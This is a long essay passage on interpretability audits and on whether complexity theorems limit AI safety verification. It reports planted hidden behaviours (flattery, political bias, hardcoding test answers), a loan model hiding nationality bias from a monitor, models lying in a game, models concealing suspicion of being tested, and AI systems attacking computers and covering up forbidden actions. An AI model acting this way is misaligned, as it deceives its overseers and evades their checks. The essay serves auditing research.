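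This audit used only behaviour, and its query was about given inputs, namely whether the model commits sabotage in any of these conversations. Such a test easily misses rare behaviour. If a model sabotages one conversation in a million, the chance of seeing sabotage at least once in 2,100 conversations is about 0.2 per cent. The sabotaging models had also not been trained to hide what they did. When given the words "The next time I'm deployed", one of them continued with a plan to insert backdoors.

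### Fourteen hidden behaviours

AuditBench covers many more models and makes them harder to question. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model. The behaviours include flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Most are habits, and only a few, such as secretly wanting users to become attached, resemble goals.

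For each behaviour, the researchers combined two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess, making 56 models in total. Some models learned the behaviour from documents describing it and others from example conversations. One method of discouraging confession trained the model only on evasive answers, and the other, KTO, also penalised confessions.

An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could use ordinary chat in every run. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

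| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Forced openings of replies, with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from an automated behavioural audit | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the model's internals. They have a second language model write many different prompts and return all the answers to the investigator. Without the second model, these techniques were no better than ordinary chat.

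How much internal tools helped depended on how the behaviour had been planted. For models trained on documents and on evasive answers, five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. Sparse autoencoders were especially useful with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The investigator recognised the scepticism in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the autoencoder, whose features pointed to regulation and criticism of government. But forced openings with varied prompts succeeded in 15 runs. For models trained with KTO, internal tools made the investigator slightly less successful.

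Some failures had little to do with the tools. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected answers to the tests. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong clue, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. In two-thirds of the runs where the investigator could use plain text completion, it never did.

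Sheshadri and colleagues observe that checking a hypothesis against the evidence is easy but coming up with the right one is hard. This resembles the difference between checking and finding that defines NP, but it is an observation about one investigator with a limited budget. The scoring also leaves out part of the difficulty, because in a real audit someone would have to work out which of the ten guesses was right.

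Planted behaviours may be easier to find than goals that emerge during ordinary training. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, which uses the same 56 models, reports that the behavioural changes are concentrated in one dominant direction of the difference between the weights before and after planting. An auditor who has the original model can isolate that direction. A goal that developed gradually might not be concentrated in this way, and the auditor might have no earlier version without the goal to compare against.

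### Models that explain themselves badly

An internal tool can also appear useful when it only helps the investigator ask better questions. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark to rule this out. They trained 720 small language models to follow hidden rules when making yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car or violate a safety policy. Each input has ten named fields, and each rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of them.

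A third of the models learned to explain their decisions correctly, a third learned no explanations, and a third learned to cite fields irrelevant to the rule. An AI agent saw ten random inputs, the model's decisions on them, and the output of one tool for them. The agent wrote down a rule, and a second language model used it to predict the decisions on 90 other inputs. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

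| Extra information | No explanations | Correct explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Vote among matching decision trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Asking the model worked best when it explained itself correctly. Otherwise, relevance patching helped most. It estimates how strongly each field influences the choice between yes and no on a given input. Plain gradients, which measure how the choice responds to tiny changes in the input, also helped, but autoencoders and circuit tracing made no reliable difference.

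Zhong and colleagues traced the difference to what each tool measures. Whether a field belonged to the rule accounted for more than half of the variation in the relevance scores. The logit lens translates intermediate activations into likely next words. In its results, the field's name accounted for 47 per cent of the variation, and the field's role in the rule accounted for about 2 per cent. Such a tool shows that a word like "colour" was in the model's input, which the auditor already knew.

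The method in the last row of the table uses neither a language model nor internal access. It collects decision trees that fit the ten examples and takes a majority vote. With misleading explanations, its result is almost the same as the best internal tool's. Knowing the form of the rule in advance therefore helped nearly as much as internal access, but an auditor who suspects a hidden goal rarely has that knowledge.

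Pando's score is an average over 90 inputs, so rare exceptions hardly affect it, as with the score for goal-directedness. This makes the query less global than it sounds, even though a rule determines the decision on every possible input.

The benchmark also comes with a theorem about what any tool can add. Let $D$ be the examples, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's decision on it. The greatest possible gain in accuracy from $W$ is at most

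$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)},$$

where $I$ is the information that $W$ provides about $Y$ beyond what the other evidence already provides. The bound applies even to an auditor with unlimited computing power. It is a limit on evidence, unlike the hardness theorems, which limit computation.

### Deception without an answer key

Researchers know the right answer when they have planted a rule in a model, but it is often unclear when the question is whether a model is being deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the conversations they would need to test a detector, ones they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. The paper is about strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something.

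They compare this with simpler behaviour in animals. A stick insect's body shape misleads predators. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned only that whining opens doors. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, acts on a belief about what the opponent will think. One way to test the dog is to see whether it gives up when its owner is clearly sceptical.

A language model trained to assess loan applications shows why it is difficult to label behaviour as deceptive. The model was rewarded for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in its summaries. It learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically, and the monitor did not detect this. The model might have planned this to hide its reasons, or it might have acquired a habit of writing critically about some people. The summaries are the same either way,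 so nobody knows whether a good detector should flag deception here.

The usual ways of collecting examples have two further problems. Researchers often put a model in a fictional scenario that encourages lying, which the model may treat as a request to role-play. A prompt can also change what the model takes to be true, so a statement that contradicts its earlier answers may be sincere.

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds and regard them as useful but insufficient. One is to look for statements that a model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive, but this still requires a way to establish what the model believes. Another is to take labels from the model's written reasoning. This works for current models, but the researchers doubt that it will remain a complete solution.

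DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) ran into this difficulty in *The Secret Agenda*. They had 38 language models play a party game in which a player with a secret role can win by lying about it, and every model lied at least once. In the models they examined with sparse autoencoders, features labelled as deception rarely became active during the lies. Turning more than 100 such features up or down did not stop the lying, although the same technique could stop a model from mentioning bananas.

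DeLeeuw and colleagues call these findings preliminary and suspect that the automatic labels are wrong or that deception is spread over many features. Another possible explanation is that the models were playing a game that allows lying, so a feature for real deception should stay inactive. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

In a second test, on insider trading, unlabelled features separated replies in which a model made the trade from replies in which it refused. Some of the most informative features concerned quantities and code for executing trades, so they may have detected the trade itself.

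Running a detector on a recorded conversation takes very little computation, but there is no reliable way to tell whether its result is right, and a faster algorithm wouldn't provide one.

### Internal evidence in audits of commercial models

Since early 2026, Anthropic has used plain-English descriptions of activations when auditing its own models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The descriptions improve because more informative ones allow better reconstructions, but the training does not reward them for being true.

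In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method helped explain why the model sometimes replied in Russian without being asked. The cause was malformed training data, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a research digest. The method also revealed that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. According to a summary called *Natural Language Autoencoders*, this happened in 16 per cent of tests of destructive actions and 26 per cent of a set of programming problems, compared with less than 1 per cent of ordinary use. In an auditing game with a deliberately misaligned model, investigators without its training data found the hidden motive 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the method and less than 3 per cent without it.

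These findings are about particular inputs, and how strong they are as evidence depends on whether the descriptions reflect the activations. One common objection, discussed in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is that the describing model might guess the surrounding text and restate it in different words. That paper tests the method on models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. Models with different secret words receive the same user message, so the describing model can't infer the word from the message alone.

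Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have independent evidence that the model suspects it is being tested. Steering the model towards or away from suspicion changed the descriptions as expected, and so did making the prompts more realistic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) accepts that some internal state therefore tracks the difference between tests and real use. This is a weaker result than showing that the English description correctly explains what the state does. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces tests with clearer answers, such as whether a description reveals that a misleading hint caused an error or that the model internally represents some information as made up.

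Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 also tested whether internal states affected the model's behaviour. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each test transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the evidence connects the state to a concrete choice. For awareness of being tested, 43 per cent of the transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the published results don't show whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, good behaviour in the tests is hard to interpret.

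These audits increasingly resemble accident investigations. Lindsey reports that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic's team now helps find out what a model was "thinking" when it did such things. Each investigation concerns one recorded event, so the investigators can rerun the model on the same text, alter its activations and see what changes, without searching through all possible inputs. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar shift from full reverse-engineering to practical problems in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

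A decision to release a model also depends on how it will behave on untested inputs. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that unknown, severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely. This is a judgement of probability, not a proof, and it is based on experience with earlier models and with training processes deliberately designed to go wrong, the details of how the models were trained, and audit results.

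For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, the report instead claims that the expected harm is low. This distinction fits the limits of sampling, since test conversations should reveal pervasive misalignment but can miss a rare context. Anthropic acknowledges that such contexts may be harder to find, and the misalignment more harmful, than it expects. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

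In November 2026, Barez, Wu and colleagues surveyed the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and asked whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They think it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable and sufficient for the most serious failures, which behavioural tests also miss. They treat these methods as one approach among several and warn that a partial or mistaken explanation can create false confidence. Benchmark results support this caution. Internal tools have helped with some models, but the best behavioural tools outperformed them in AuditBench.

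### Telling hardness apart from other causes of failure

The successful audits are compatible with every hardness theorem in the preceding sections. Those theorems concern algorithms that must be right about every network, whereas the teams in the 2025 audit needed one right answer about one network and could use luck, experience and the training data. The teams also didn't solve the problems the theorems cover, such as finding the smallest circuit that matches a model on all inputs.

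The failures don't confirm the theorems either. In Pando, the exact question is easy to compute. If each of the ten fields had two possible values, 1,024 runs of the model would show its decision on every input. The agents did badly because they saw only ten examples. A rule that uses four such fields has 16 outcomes to determine, and ten yes-or-no decisions carry at most ten bits of information. In AuditBench, the investigator sometimes had the decisive clue and ignored it, and the party game had no agreed answer.

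To help separate these causes, an experimenter could tell auditors the suspected goal and ask them only to confirm or reject it. If they can do this reliably but can't find the goal by themselves, the difficulty lies in the search. If they still disagree after seeing all the evidence, the definition or the labels are at fault. The experimenter could also give auditors more computing time but no new evidence. If even an exhaustive analysis of the evidence leaves several answers open, the problem is identifiability.

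To test whether a difficult search is also computationally hard, researchers would need an exact query and a series of trained networks of increasing size. AuditBench and Pando each used models of only one size for their main results. In Pando, the accuracy of relevance patching falls from 97 per cent for rules with one field to 61 per cent for rules with four, but this decline mostly reflects a shortage of evidence, because the number of examples stays at ten.

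A modified Pando could provide the test. Auditors would get the weights, run the model as often as they liked, and decide whether any input makes it depart from a stated rule. The number of fields would grow from 10 to, say, 300, so trying every input would soon become impossible. The departures would have to arise in ordinary training, since we already know that an attacker can plant behaviour that no efficient inspector can find.

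If a method that reads the weights stayed fast and accurate as the number of fields grew, it would mean that trained networks have a structure that makes this query easy, even if the query is hard in the worst case. If the running time of every known method grew exponentially with the number of fields, even though checking a known departure took only one run of the model, that would be evidence that the query is hard for trained networks too.

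## How the theorems are used and misused in arguments

Critics of interpretability often appeal to limits on what anyone can compute, explain or prove, and conclude that looking inside AI systems cannot make them safe. Some optimists reply that the methods work in practice, so the limits are irrelevant. Many of these arguments are missing a premise, and several of the critics' arguments do not use a hardness theorem.

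### From NP-hardness to safety

The bluntest argument is that explaining neural networks is NP-hard, so interpretability cannot support claims about safety. The closest published version is more careful. *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024), a forerunner of the 2025 paper on circuit queries, proves that finding the smallest sufficient circuit is NP-hard. It challenges a popular belief among cognitive scientists that an artificial network's workings should be easy to extract because researchers can read every weight and change any activation, which they cannot do with a brain. The theorem shows that this full access does not make extraction easy in general.

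Adolfi and colleagues suggest that separating relevant circuits from everything else is "infeasible to do reliably for increasingly larger networks". This follows if "reliably" means "for every network" and the circuit has to be the smallest. To apply this to the networks developers train, they would also have to show that those networks are about as hard to analyze as the worst case.

The theorems support a conclusion about safety only if safety depends on finding the smallest circuit, and often it doesn't. A developer can still study a circuit that is 20 per cent larger than necessary. The "error" in Adolfi and colleagues' approximation theorems is the number of surplus units, and a circuit with surplus units still gives exactly the same output as the network. The theorems therefore don't support their suspicion that results in the field are messy partly because errors build up and cannot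 be kept small.

Adolfi and colleagues caution against treating interpretability as a shortcut, but they do not say it is useless for safety. They call their evidence preliminary and expect tractable methods to need either restrictions on the architecture or more knowledge of a problem's structure. They also recommend dealing with safety earlier, for instance by choosing training data carefully. That may be good advice, but the theorems don't support it, because the paper does not analyse how hard it is to predict what a model will learn from a dataset.

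### Complexity in the everyday sense

Other critics call networks "complex" or "intractable" without referring to complexity theory. Park (2022), in *The limited upside of interpretability*, argues that advanced AI systems will probably be computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can predict what they will do without running them. Astronomers can calculate the Earth's position millions of years ahead, but ecologists have no such shortcut for an ecosystem. Park expects AI systems to resemble ecosystems and so doubts that data from inside a model can replace running it.

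Park cites no theorem about neural networks, and argues instead from an analogy with biology and the failure of the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate the brain. Irreducibility is also a different property from NP-hardness. A network may well be irreducible in the sense that a forward pass is the fastest way to find its output on one input, but the hardness theorems are about searching through many inputs or parts.

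Several readers replied to Park that safety does not require predicting everything. Erik said that nobody can predict the chess program AlphaZero's moves without running it, but someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. Beth said that Park's argument would also imply that we can't predict people, yet we predict them quite well from their goals and habits. Park agreed with Beth, and told a third reader that the main point was doubt that interpretability would progress fast enough to solve alignment in a short time. That doubt is a forecast about research, and it could be right whether or not AI systems are irreducible.

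Another commenter objected that finding the kinds of misbehaviour researchers can already imagine does not show that they would find the rest. This is a fair point, because a query such as "Does the model check whether it is being tested?" is much narrower than "Could anything this model does be lethal?"

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make a related case in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They think it unlikely that anyone could distil the behaviour of an advanced model, which takes up terabytes, into a paragraph of less than a kilobyte. They cite no theorem either, but a counting argument makes their intuition precise. A kilobyte is 8,000 bits, so there are only $2^{8000}$ texts of that length, compared with $2^{8 \times 10^{12}}$ possible files of one terabyte. So almost no terabyte file has a complete description that fits into a kilobyte.

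But trained models are not typical files, and an explanation does not have to determine every output. The explanation "This model adds chocolate to recipes because reward models favour it" is less than 100 bytes long and can be true of a model of any size.

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that short explanations leave out rare cases, where the risks often are. This is correct, but it also counts against the method they prefer, representation engineering, which reads and edits patterns of activity associated with properties such as honesty. Such a pattern is itself a short summary of a very large model, so they need a separate reason to expect it to hold in rare cases.

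Hendrycks and Hiscott's stronger evidence is the field's record. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a classifier, barely changed when researchers randomized layers of the network. Analyzing one circuit in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, took months, and the circuit worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Results like these can justify their recommendation to spend less on mechanistic methods, without any claim that the methods are bound to fail.

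Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, tries to turn the intuition into a proof by contradiction. Cheng argues that if human-readable rules fully described a language model's behaviour on all inputs, they would amount to an expert system, the kind of rule-based program that dominated AI in the 1980s. Since expert systems are weaker than language models, Cheng concludes that no such rules can exist.

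The last step is mistaken because the rules people wrote by hand were weaker than language models, but this doesn't show that every possible set of rules is. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that any neural network can in principle be converted into a huge decision tree of "if" statements that nobody could understand. Cheng could repair the argument by requiring the rules to be short enough for a person to grasp, but would then have to show that no set of rules that short can match a language model.

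Cheng also concludes that nobody can tell genuine alignment from performed alignment, because the valuable part of a model is opaque. This assumes that the difference lies in the opaque part. A model might deceive people in ways too subtle to explain and still have a simple internal signal of when it is doing so. Cheng still recommends interpretability research, aimed at local causal understanding and the most dangerous blind spots.

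### Short explanations that are wrong somewhere

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) proves a theorem about short explanations. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, written $K(f)$, which is the length of the shortest program that computes a function $f$. An explanation of a model $f$ is a simpler function $g$ that approximates it. If $K(g)$ is smaller than $K(f)$, then $g$ must differ from $f$ on at least one input. Otherwise the shortest program for $g$ would also compute $f$, which is impossible because it is shorter than $K(f)$. This is a limit on length, so unlimited computing power would not remove it.

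Even one input that an explanation gets wrong can matter, depending on what the explanation is for. Suppose a classifier with 300 features outputs 1 on a random list of 1,000 inputs and 0 on all others. An exact description needs about 290,000 bits. The explanation "it always outputs 0" is far shorter and is wrong on only 1,000 of the $2^{300}$ inputs. It describes typical behaviour almost perfectly, but if those 1,000 inputs trigger sabotage, it omits the behaviour a safety researcher is looking for.

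Rao uses the theorem to derive a "regulatory impossibility" result: no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error. The proof uses the error on the worst input, so for a yes-or-no classifier the error is 1 if the answer to even one input is wrong, and 0 otherwise. The result would not follow if regulators measured the average error.

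Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. Rao suggests that the article may contradict itself when the system must also be accurate. It would if it required one simple explanation that is correct for every input, but a user interpreting one output needs only a local explanation, which Rao's own results show can be much simpler. For instance, if a model's output changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, its output at one input is within 0.02 of its output at every input less than 0.01 away. The theorem does support Rao's recommendation that regulators specify how much error they will accept.

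### Impossibility results about AI in general

Yampolskiy applies a similar idea to superintelligent systems, arguing that some of their decisions will have no explanation that is "both 100% accurate and comprehensible". His example is a neural network that uses 100 features of an applicant to decide on a loan. He considers an explanation that mentions only the top one or two features inaccurate, because the others also contributed.

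This leaves out sufficient reasons. If a low income and a recent default force a rejection whatever the other 98 features are, naming those two is a completely accurate answer to "What was enough to decide this?" Some decisions have no short sufficient reason, depending on the model and the applicant.

Yampolskiy argues that an explanation has to compress the model without losing relevant information, and that no method can shorten every sequence of bits. This proves that some sequences cannot be shortened, but not that any particular decision is one of them. Yampolskiy accepts that simple systems, such as a program that plays noughts and crosses, are explainable. A conclusion about safety would require showing that the unexplainable decisions include the dangerous ones.

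Yampolskiy later helped to point out this weakness in *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), which lists dozens of impossibility results and marks which ones have been proved. It marks his unexplainability and incomprehensibility results as unproven, because both treat an explanation as a proof. Brcic and Yampolskiy also note that his argument that AI is uncontrollable applies to any sufficiently complex agent, including a person trying to control themselves, and take this as a sign that the notion of control needs more work. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) had used unexplainability as part of a wider case that AI cannot be controlled, and that part depends on the unproven result.

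Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that nobody can obtain a 100 per cent guarantee of safety, but that "probabilistic guarantees are attainable". This conclusion is much weaker than the survey's title might suggest.

A newsletter post, *humility about the unknowable*, similarly argues that if a model is capable of universal computation, no circuit-tracing can guarantee "a complete accounting of all its future behaviours", and calls this a mathematical theorem. The theorem is evidently Rice's, which assumes unlimited memory, and a transformer with a fixed context window doesn't have that. A safety argument also needs far less than a complete account of future behaviour.

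The post objects to company leaders who promise an "MRI for AI", a phrase that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has used. Amodei argues that developers struggle to rule out harmful behaviour because they do not understand what happens inside their models. Interpretability might well help with this. But ruling out a behaviour means showing that no input produces it, so the hardness theorems apply to any efficient method meant to do this for every network.

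The most ambitious argument of this kind is in Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, which presents five "pillars of impossibility". One is that the safe settings of a network's weights have measure zero, meaning that they take up no volume at all among the possible settings, so training will practically never find one. A very small network is enough to refute this. Let it have two inputs between 0 and 1, and count it as unsafe whenever

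$$\mathrm{relu}(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b) > 0.$$

If both weights are between 0 and 0.4 and $b$ is between −1.1 and −0.9, the sum is never more than −0.1, so the network is safe on every input, even if the inputs vary by a further 0.05. These settings fill a box of volume $0.4 \times 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.032$. Yao's proof fails because it assumes that an arbitrarily small change to the weights can eliminate even a comfortable safety margin.

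Safe networks could be rare among capable ones, but rarity alone does not prevent training from finding them. Training already finds networks that can translate between languages, which are also extremely rare among all possible networks.

### True explanations of untrustworthy models

People can also conclude too much from an explanation that comes with a formal guarantee. A buyer or regulator might read "provably correct explanation" as "trustworthy model". The researchers who prove such guarantees tend to be careful about what they claim. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) claims only to clarify when someone can or cannot obtain explanations efficiently, and Hadad and colleagues state the neighbourhood and tolerance for which each of their circuits holds.

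Suppose a bank's model rejects everyone whose income is below a certain limit and also everyone of a certain nationality. An applicant who meets both conditions asks for the reason. Low income is a sufficient reason, and a verifier can prove that it forces the rejection. It is also as short as a reason can be, since it uses a single feature. But nationality is a sufficient reason too. If the bank gives only low income as the reason, its explanation is true but hides the discrimination.

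Brcic and Yampolskiy describe this as a general problem. When several explanations fit a decision, a deceptive system or company can choose one that makes a harmful decision look harmless. They only sketch a proof, but the bank's two rules are enough to show that this can happen.

A better query is whether any two applicants who differ only in nationality get different verdicts. If none do, the nationality feature never affects a decision, although the model could still discriminate through a correlated feature such as address. But this query is NP-complete for neural networks, by the same kind of reduction from 3-SAT as for hidden units. The answer also wouldn't settle what the model aims at, unless an aim is defined only in terms of verdicts.

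### Success in practice

In the discussion of Park's essay, Erik compared the argument to impossibility results that "sometimes don't matter in practice", such as the no-free-lunch theorems. According to these theorems, all learning algorithms do equally well on average over all possible problems. People have still built useful learning algorithms, because real problems are not a random selection from all possible ones. Similarly, satisfiability is NP-complete, but solvers handle many of the instances that come up in practice.

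This is true with the word "sometimes". But a method's success so far doesn't show that the theorems never matter. Concluding that they never do assumes future models will share whatever property made the method succeed. The assumption is reasonable for a slightly updated version of the same model, but much less so for a model that was rewarded in training for evading the method.

Yao thinks optimists are wrong to rely on the typical performance of advanced AI, because a capable system with the wrong goals will look for edge cases and so turn every deployment into a worst case. By contrast, programmers rightly ignore the slow worst case of quicksort, a common sorting algorithm, because it is fast on average.

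Arguing that worst-case hardness results apply to a system because it exploits loopholes confuses two meanings of "worst case". If a system exploits loopholes, its behavior in the worst situations matters, which is a good reason to ask about all inputs instead of typical ones. In complexity theory, the worst case also covers all the networks that a verifier might have to check. Looking for loopholes in the world doesn't make a system's weights encode a hard logical formula. A network with only 10 ReLU units is easy to verify, even if an adversary chooses its inputs.

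Yao's argument would work if training, or the model itself, shaped the weights in a way that made them hard to inspect. This could happen, but we would need evidence about training to show that it does.

Some interpretability researchers also aim for worst-case guarantees, not just typical performance, including Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*.

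### What the theorems do support

The hardness theorems are useful for rejecting certain promises. Suppose a company sells a program that takes any neural network and any simple property, such as "the output is never 1 when the first feature is 0", and promises that it always decides quickly and correctly whether the property holds for all inputs. Unless P = NP, no such program exists, so a buyer can reject the promise without testing the program. The promise becomes possible if the program may answer "don't know", run for a very long time on some networks, or accept only networks of a certain kind.

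If a method works only on certain networks, its developers should say what structure it relies on, such as a small number of ReLU units or decision trees in which most inputs reach a leaf quickly. Yao's proposal to limit AI systems to those whose safety people can verify is one way to guarantee such a structure. When developers don't build the structure in, they need a feasible way to check that a trained model has it. A method that works only if a particular unit never fires doesn't help much if nobody can establish that it never fires, and deciding this is coNP-complete in general.

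The theorems also give a reason to be precise in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Suppose auditors find no sabotage in 2,100 test conversations. If these are a random sample of the conversations the model will have after release, the result shows with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 0.14 per cent of those conversations will contain sabotage. A safety case that depends on the stronger claim that no conversation can lead to sabotage needs other support for it.

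The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that computer scientists "cannot yet provide robust, quantifiable assurances" that AI systems will avoid specific harmful behaviours. This wording is careful because it describes the methods available now and leaves open whether better ones are possible.

### Five questions for any such argument

Five questions help to check whether a theorem or experiment supports the conclusion that someone draws from it.

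1. Which query does it answer?
2. Over which inputs?
3. For which models?
4. In the worst case or typically?
5. Exactly or approximately?

If the answers differ between the evidence and the conclusion, the argument needs another premise. The abstract of *The Alignment Trap* contains a good example to test: "Verifying a policy's safety is coNP-complete, even for non-zero error tolerances."

A policy is a function from inputs to outputs, and a separate rule, defined in advance, determines which outputs are unsafe. The query is whether the fraction of inputs with unsafe outputs is at most some tolerance $\varepsilon$. It concerns only the outputs, not the policy's goals or internal mechanisms.

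The proof covers all $2^m$ input strings of $m$ bits and weights them equally. In real use, most of these strings would never occur and a few would occur very often.

The theorem covers every policy that a sufficiently expressive architecture can implement. To prove it, Yao turns a logical formula with $m$ variables into a policy that is safe on exactly the inputs that make the formula true, and this policy doesn't have to come from training.

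The result is about the worst case over policies, so it doesn't show how hard it is to verify a typical trained model.

**Exact or approximate.** The claim goes wrong on this point. If the formula is false for even one assignment, the policy is unsafe on at least one input in $2^m$, so the proof works only for tolerances below $2^{-m}$. With such a tolerance, "at most $\varepsilon$" means the same as "never". Yao states this condition in the theorem but not in the abstract, and then argues that a realistic requirement of $10^{-9}$ is in the intractable range. With 30 or more input bits, the proof doesn't cover that requirement, because $2^{-30}$ is already smaller than $10^{-9}$. With 29 or fewer it does, but then there are at most about 537 million inputs, and a computer can test them all.

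Adding one input bit to the construction makes the exact query coNP-hard for any fixed tolerance up to one half. When this bit is 0, the policy is unsafe on exactly as many inputs as the tolerance allows. When it is 1, the policy is unsafe wherever the formula is false. The policy then exceeds the tolerance exactly when the formula is false for some assignment.

This repaired theorem is true, but the problem is hard only because it requires distinguishing a policy that just meets the limit from one that may exceed it by a single input. Safety engineers rarely need such precision. About three billion random tests without an unsafe output give 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below $10^{-9}$, whatever $m$ is. For a deployed system, engineers would also need test inputs that represent real use and a reliable way to recognise unsafe outputs.

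It is true that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can decide for every such policy whether any input makes it unsafe. But concluding that "nobody can verify that this trained model is safe enough" also requires evidence about the model, the inputs it will receive and the error rate its users can accept.
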